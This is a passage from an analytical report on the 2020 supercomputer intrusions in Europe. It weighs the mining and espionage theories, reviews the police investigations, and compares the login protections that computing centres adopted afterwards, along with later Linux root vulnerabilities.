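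When LRZ's interviewer mentioned that the FBI had concluded China was responsible, Kranzlmüller replied that there was no evidence for this either. According to Cado, the FBI's warning that week was about espionage against research centres in general. Cado thought criminals after money were the more likely culprits if the mining reports were true.

There is better evidence that one group carried out most of the break-ins. Doman said that similar file names and network traces suggested this, though there was no official confirmation. These similarities don't identify the attackers.

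### Was it about mining?

Five days after the advisory, EGI (2020) described the problem more cautiously. Malicious actors had targeted supercomputers and other facilities across Europe, it wrote, and mining malware had affected them "in some instances". EGI had no evidence so far that its own federation's data centres were among them. The statements from individual centres vary a good deal:

| Centre | Public position on mining |
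|---|---|
| Edinburgh (ARCHER) | The university called media reports of mining "incorrect" |
| Garching (LRZ) | The director called it a hypothesis that nobody had yet proven |
| Bath (Balena) | Davenport reported "preparatory work" by the hackers and did not mention mining |
| Jülich | No known statement |

Edinburgh, the best-known British victim, issued the clearest of these denials, saying that the intruders had not mined cryptocurrency there, and The Block amended its article because of it. Somebody mined Monero on some academic machines, but the general claim that intruders hacked Europe's supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency goes further than the evidence.

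Kranzlmüller argued that LRZ would have noticed mining at once because it constantly monitors its systems, including their power consumption. This is a good argument against large-scale mining, but a weaker one against a mining program on one or two login nodes, which would barely change the electricity use of so large a machine.

According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Attacks on high-performance computers by crypto miners*, he also told the news site heise online that the nature of the attack pointed to professionals interested in more than mining. Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage.

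Mining would have been a possible but odd cover for a spy, because it uses a lot of processor time, which can get intruders noticed, and some of these intruders may have gone unnoticed since January. The cover would have helped only after discovery, if administrators found the mining program and stopped looking. A simpler explanation, which requires no planned deception, is that one group mined on some of its machines and used others, including supercomputers, as relays and to collect more credentials. This fits the four roles in the advisory and Edinburgh's denial, but it doesn't explain what the intruders meant to do with the credentials.

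### Was it about Covid-19 research?

The attacks became public two months into the pandemic, and some British media suspected that the intruders wanted vaccine research. In the LRZ interview, Kranzlmüller gave three reasons for doubting this. LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the beginning of the year, when the first hacks took place. The researchers' data and algorithms are so specialised that outsiders would struggle to use them, and scientists publish such results anyway.

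The timing is the strongest of the three points, although it is better evidence of why the intruders came than of what they did later. By May these machines were running plenty of Covid-19 work, such as the Osnabrück group's forecasts at Jülich. The point about publication is weaker, because results can be valuable in the months before they are published.

According to BornCity, Kranzlmüller also told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that LRZ's log files showed no sign of large amounts of data leaving. Given what the second tool did, the reliability of those logs depends on where LRZ kept them. Even reliable logs would rule out only bulk theft, since an SSH key is a tiny file. Beuth also thought it very likely that Covid-19 data was not the goal.

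Besides possible theft, investigators were also trying to find out whether anyone had falsified data, according to LRZ's newsletter of 4 June. An intruder can falsify data without copying any of it off the system.

### A different threat: Kobalos

In February 2021 the security company ESET described Kobalos, a small but complex piece of malware for Linux and Unix systems. A headline in EGI CSIRT's *Security workshop at ISGC 2021* (2021) called it a new threat to HPC systems. ESET did not link Kobalos to the mining cases, so its findings cannot fill the gaps in what is known about the May 2020 attacks, although both involved intruders on supercomputers and the reports came nine months apart.

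### The criminal investigations

Bavaria's state police took over the LRZ case and had seven investigators working in Garching by mid-May. In *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*, Adjei (2020), a member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government who had attacked the supercomputers and why. In the latest official account of the investigation, the science ministry replied on 12 August that neither the culprits nor their motives were known so far.

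The ministry added that the state police were working with the federal criminal police, the federal cybersecurity office and the police of other affected states. A cyber unit of Bavaria's domestic intelligence service was also involved. That unit handles attacks on especially important institutions as well as attacks in which officials cannot initially rule out a foreign government's role, so its involvement does not show that anyone suspected a foreign government.

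Adjei also asked whether stricter security could have prevented the attacks. The ministry did not answer directly, but wrote that the centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching used state-of-the-art protection, and that the computers from which users sign in are outside the centres' authority and pose "a certain risk". It added that the three centres were using a detailed analysis of the incident to harden their systems. They do not appear to have published it.

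No German authority appears to have announced an arrest, a suspect or any other outcome since then. This would not be unusual. In its reply to Adjei, the ministry also listed 13 earlier attacks on hospitals and universities that Bavarian police had recorded from 2017 to 2019, and the police had not identified the culprit in any of them.

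## How login rules changed and what each change can stop

After May 2020 several centres changed how users sign in, and the new rules are some of the best public evidence of what the centres learned. A simple test of each rule is whether it would stop a thief who has copied a private key with no passphrase. An intruder with root access on the computer the user signs in from is harder to stop, because they can also record what the user types.

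### A password as well as a key

When ARCHER reopened, users needed both an SSH key with a passphrase and their ARCHER password, and a notice quoted by Computing told them not to reuse an old key or password. ARCHER's operators could not check the passphrase, but they could enforce the password. A thief who had only the key file could therefore not log in. Queen Mary University of London requires the same combination on its Apocrita cluster, and QMUL's *ssh tutorial* gives the 2020 attack as the reason.

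The password is a weakness because it is the same at every login. The intruders recorded credentials from outgoing SSH connections, so a user who logged in to ARCHER from a hijacked cluster where she also kept her key would have given them both the password and the key they needed to get back into ARCHER.

The rule also makes automation difficult, because an unattended script would need the password saved in a file, where a thief could take it along with the key.

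### One-time codes

Karlsruhe dealt with recorded passwords by adding a one-time code, a six-digit number that changes every 30 seconds. A phone app or small device calculates the code from a secret shared with the centre. Each code works only once, so someone who records it when it is used cannot log in with it later.

In August 2020, KIT introduced the codes and allowed SSH keys again, but only keys that users registered in a central portal. A registered key works only after the user signs in with her password and a code, and then only for a limited time. NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys*, the guide to the university's national systems, sets the limit at one hour.

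Other systems in the state have longer limits. bwHPC Wiki's *SSH Key Authentication for HPC Clusters* lists eight hours for bwUniCluster 3.0 in Karlsruhe, and twelve for Helix in Heidelberg and NEMO 2 in Freiburg. In 2020 KIT's limit was one hour on all its HPC systems, so it has since lengthened the limit on its university cluster, giving up some security for convenience.

The length of this period matters because the published rules do not tie an unlocked key to the user's own computer. A thief could keep trying a stolen key until its owner signed in, and with a twelve-hour limit, the key would then work for the rest of the working day.

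NHR@KIT observes that people often use one key pair for years and lose track of where they have put it, so keys registered through the portal now expire after six months and users cannot register them again. The systems also ignore any authorized_keys file in a user's home directory. Otherwise, an intruder who got in once could add their own key to that file and use it to return after the centre had cancelled the stolen one.

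Such a rule works only if the machine enforces it. Freiburg, where intruders entered the NEMO cluster in 2020, had the same policy, but a configuration error let keys in local files work anyway. NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (January 2026) announced the correction and described the earlier behaviour as "never intended".

Karlsruhe and Freiburg also accept hardware keys, small devices that hold the private key and sign only when the user touches them. They are the best protection against a copied key file because the private key never leaves the device. Hardware keys need no code and last 720 days, but scripts that run unattended can't use them.

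The Max Planck Society's computing centre, MPCDF, went further and stopped accepting SSH keys for login, so a stolen private key can't be used to log in there. Everyone must enter a password and a code, and users outside its network must first pass through a gateway machine. In *Two-factor authentication (2FA)*, MPCDF explains the two-factor rule by citing the 2020 attack, which it says exploited leaked login credentials.

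MPCDF reduces the inconvenience by letting users reuse a connection. After a user signs in once, later connections from the same computer go through the one already open. The centre's sample settings keep that connection available for twelve hours, so a script can work for much of the day after someone types a code. The script can't run unattended for weeks, and the gateways' weekly restart ends any connection still open. An intruder who controls the user's computer can use the open connection too.

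By contrast, TU Darmstadt's *2FA at Lichtenberg HPC* (2025) announced that password logins would need a second factor from 8 December 2025, but exempted logins with SSH keys. The university argues that keys are safer than passwords because a user needs both the key file and its passphrase, which already amounts to two factors.

That is true only if the user has set a passphrase. TU Darmstadt's *New ssh policies* (2025) urges users always to set one, but the server cannot check whether they have. The planned rule would help against guessed or recorded passwords without disrupting scripts. It would not stop an attacker with a stolen key that has no passphrase, and in 2020 such a key could give access to one centre after another. LRZ, by contrast, strongly discourages key logins because attackers can steal keys, and expects most users to sign in with a password.

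### Keys that run one command

Codes would have made unattended data transfers impossible at Karlsruhe, so KIT created an exception called a command key. It works at any time without a code, but runs only a single command that the user has specified in advance. According to NHR@KIT, the key must also be limited to one network address or a small group of them and be approved by an administrator, and it expires after a month.

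The bwHPC Wiki gives the example of a key that only allows copying files out of one directory. Someone who steals this key can read those files but cannot open a command line, so they have no obvious way to run a program that exploits a flaw to become root.

Limiting the addresses from which a command key can be used adds less protection than it seems to, because the key is usually stored on the machine that runs the script, and that machine has the approved address. An intruder who finds the key there can use it from there, so most of the protection comes from limiting which commands the key can run.

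Users at Freiburg can also download their data with a command key while the centre has switched off interactive logins and their jobs continue, as the bwHPC Wiki explains in *Copying Data from NEMO2 While SSH Login is Disabled*. A similar arrangement might have helped SuperMUC-NG's users in May 2020, although LRZ would first have had to be sure that the intruders couldn't misuse it.

This adds administrative work because someone has to review each key and users have to renew it every month. A workflow that needs many different commands is also hard to fit into one.

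### Limits between centres

Dresden made the biggest change to how scientists worked. According to TU Dresden ZIH's *Security Restrictions*, the attack spread through direct SSH access to other computing centres, so the university blocked SSH connections from its supercomputers to anywhere outside the campus. It accepted incoming connections only from the campus or through a VPN, which gives a remote computer an encrypted link into the campus network.

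The outgoing limit gives users less reason to keep keys for other centres in Dresden, or to type the passwords for them there, so an intruder would find fewer credentials to steal. It would not stop an intruder from copying a private key there and using it from somewhere else.

Scripts could no longer send results directly from Dresden to another supercomputer over SSH, and users had to move data through separate transfer nodes. TU Dresden ZIH acknowledged that this would change "convenient workflows" and asked users who could no longer do their work to contact support.

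Karlsruhe's restriction on incoming connections is looser. NHR@KIT's *Login* lists the permitted networks, which include every university in Baden-Württemberg, the other national computing centres and many other German research institutions. Everyone else needs a VPN or a special arrangement. The restriction keeps out a thief working from a rented server, but the 2020 intruders often worked from hijacked university machines, and a hijacked cluster at another German centre would probably be on a permitted network.

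### Jülich's from clause

Jülich makes each user specify the networks from which she will sign in. She does this with a from clause, an entry beside her public key that limits the addresses from which the key works. Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani take their students through the steps:

1. The student looks up her current internet address, which in the example is 93.199.55.163.
2. She replaces the second half with zeros and adds "/16", which gives the range 93.199.0.0/16.
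3. She adds a second range, 10.0.0.0/8, and writes both in front of her public key as from="93.199.0.0/16,10.0.0.0/8".
4. She uploads the whole line to Judoor, Jülich's account portal, for each system she wants to use.

An address of this type (IPv4) has 32 bits, and "/16" fixes the first 16. The other 16 can take any value, so the range holds 2^16 = 65,536 addresses. The key therefore works from roughly 0.0015% of all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses. The course's only stated reason for choosing such a wide range is simplicity, but it presumably saves students from editing the entry whenever their internet provider gives them a new address.

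The second range is much larger, at 16.8 million addresses, but it adds little risk from outside. Only private networks use these addresses, which do not work as source addresses on the public internet. Students need the range later in the course, when they connect to a compute node through a login node.

If a thief copies this student's key and tries it from the hijacked university machine in Kraków that the intruders used in 2020, Jülich refuses the login because the address is outside both ranges. The key still works if the thief controls a computer inside 93.199.0.0/16, such as the student's own.

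The clause is therefore weakest against the attack described in the first section, in which a researcher keeps her key on a university cluster so that she can send data to Jülich. She has to list the cluster's network for her transfers to work, so an intruder on the cluster can sign in to Jülich just as she does.

Even then, the clause limits the damage, because the intruder has to keep connecting through a listed network. Without the clause, a copied key would still work from anywhere, even after the university had cleaned its cluster.

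The course tells staff at Forschungszentrum Jülich to add 134.94.0.0/16 as well, a range that includes the JURECA login node in its example (134.94.0.185). An intruder who controlled that node and had a staff member's private key could use the key to enter Jülich's other systems.

Scripts can run unattended from any listed address, which is the clause's main advantage over codes. The clause is inconvenient for people who travel, because a scientist who wants to sign in from a hotel has to register a new address range first and wait for the change to take effect.

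It is unclear when Jülich made the `from` clause compulsory. The rule was in force by 12 March 2024, when Strube and Sabrina Benassou told students in an earlier edition of the course that the centre restricted where they could log in from. In *OpenSSH sicher konfigurieren*, Grünter (2022) recommended the clause to administrators of computers on Jülich's campus network but left it optional. That advice did not cover the supercomputers, which may already have had a stricter rule.

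The 2020 attack is a plausible reason for the rule, since a from clause is mainly useful against stolen keys. But neither edition of the course mentions the attack, and the earlier one came almost four years after it. The course also covers only the older systems, so it is unclear what JUPITER, Jülich's newer supercomputer, requires in 2026.

The rules compare as follows:

| Login rule | Thief with only a copied key | Intruder with root on the user's computer | Unattended scripts |
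|---|---|---|---|
| Key and password (ARCHER) | Cannot sign in | Can record the password and return | Only with a stored password |
| Password and code, no keys (MPCDF) | Cannot sign in | Can use a connection she has opened | For part of a day after each login |
| Key unlocked by a code (Karlsruhe) | Can sign in while the key is unlocked | Can sign in while the key is unlocked | Until the key locks again |
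| Command key (Karlsruhe) | Can run one command from an approved address | Can run one command | Yes, for that command |
| Key alone (Darmstadt's plan) | Can sign in | Can sign in | Yes |
| Key with a from clause (Jülich) | Can sign in from a listed range | Can sign in | Yes, from a listed range |

MPCDF's rule protects best against stolen keys. Karlsruhe's combination seems the better compromise for a centre whose users depend on automation, because it waives the code only for keys that can do very little.

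### Once an intruder is inside

An intruder who gets past the login has an ordinary account on a machine with hundreds or thousands of other users. Separating those users limits what the intruder can see. Jülich partly separates them by giving each job exclusive use of its compute nodes, according to Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, but all users still share the login nodes.

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), a paper from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center, describes a stricter system that separates users' processes, files, network traffic and accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips). This makes it harder to use one stolen account to look for credentials in others. But the operating system enforces most of the separation, so the separation offers little protection against an intruder with root access.

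Centres therefore also have to fix the flaws that let users become root. Bath's paired login nodes make this easier, because staff can update one while users work on the other. The compute nodes still have to restart, and long jobs can delay that.

### Heidelberg and the flaw of April 2026

When Heidelberg University closed the login nodes of its Helix supercomputer on 30 April 2026, its notice to users mentioned only a Linux vulnerability. The university's *Security vulnerability in Linux* (2026), from the same day, links to CVE-2026-31431, the catalogue number of Copy Fail. Helix uses one-time codes much as Karlsruhe does, but they would not have stopped anyone with a valid account from exploiting the flaw after signing in.

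ECMWF's *Blog from April, 2026* (2026), from the European weather forecasting centre, explains how Copy Fail works. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. A bug in one of the kernel's cryptographic components lets an ordinary user change such a copy, even if she can only read the file. If the file is a setuid program belonging to root, she can change what it does and then run it with root privileges.

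Closing the login nodes made sense because an attacker must be able to run commands on the machine before exploiting the flaw, but it does not stop jobs that users have already submitted. EPFL in Lausanne disabled its login nodes over the same flaw but let running jobs continue, according to EPFL SCITAS's *Security Incident* (2026). If one of those jobs had contained the exploit, its owner could have become root on a compute node. Staff searched the logs and had no confirmed evidence of compromised data.

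Centres could take much longer than Heidelberg did. EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) gave sites in the EGI federation until the start of 13 May to install a fix, apply a temporary protection or switch off the affected services. Sites that failed to act risked suspension. The deadline was two weeks after the disclosure, although the advisory described the public exploit as "very easy" to use.

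Centres also can't install a fix quickly if none exists yet. Hamburg University of Technology closed its HPC system on 11 May 2026 over the third serious flaw of this kind in three weeks, and planned to reopen it on 18 May, once an update was available, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026). In October, Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) reported six more Linux flaws, one of which had a working root exploit and no merged fix. Until a fix is available, a centre has to find a temporary protection, close the machine or accept the risk.

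### AI models on the same machines

Researchers now also use these shared machines to train AI models. In the course by Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani, students download a dataset of pet photographs and the weights of an image model, which are the numbers it learned in earlier training. The weights go into the project's shared storage. Both are public, so a thief would gain nothing by copying them. Another project's shared storage might hold unpublished weights or confidential training data, which an intruder with root access could copy.

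The weights file in the course is only 83 MB, small enough to be copied out of the centre without attracting attention. The weights of a large language model are far larger, so monitoring outgoing traffic would be more likely to catch their theft. Monitoring would not catch an intruder who changed the training data and copied nothing. The researchers might notice only that their model performed a little worse than expected.
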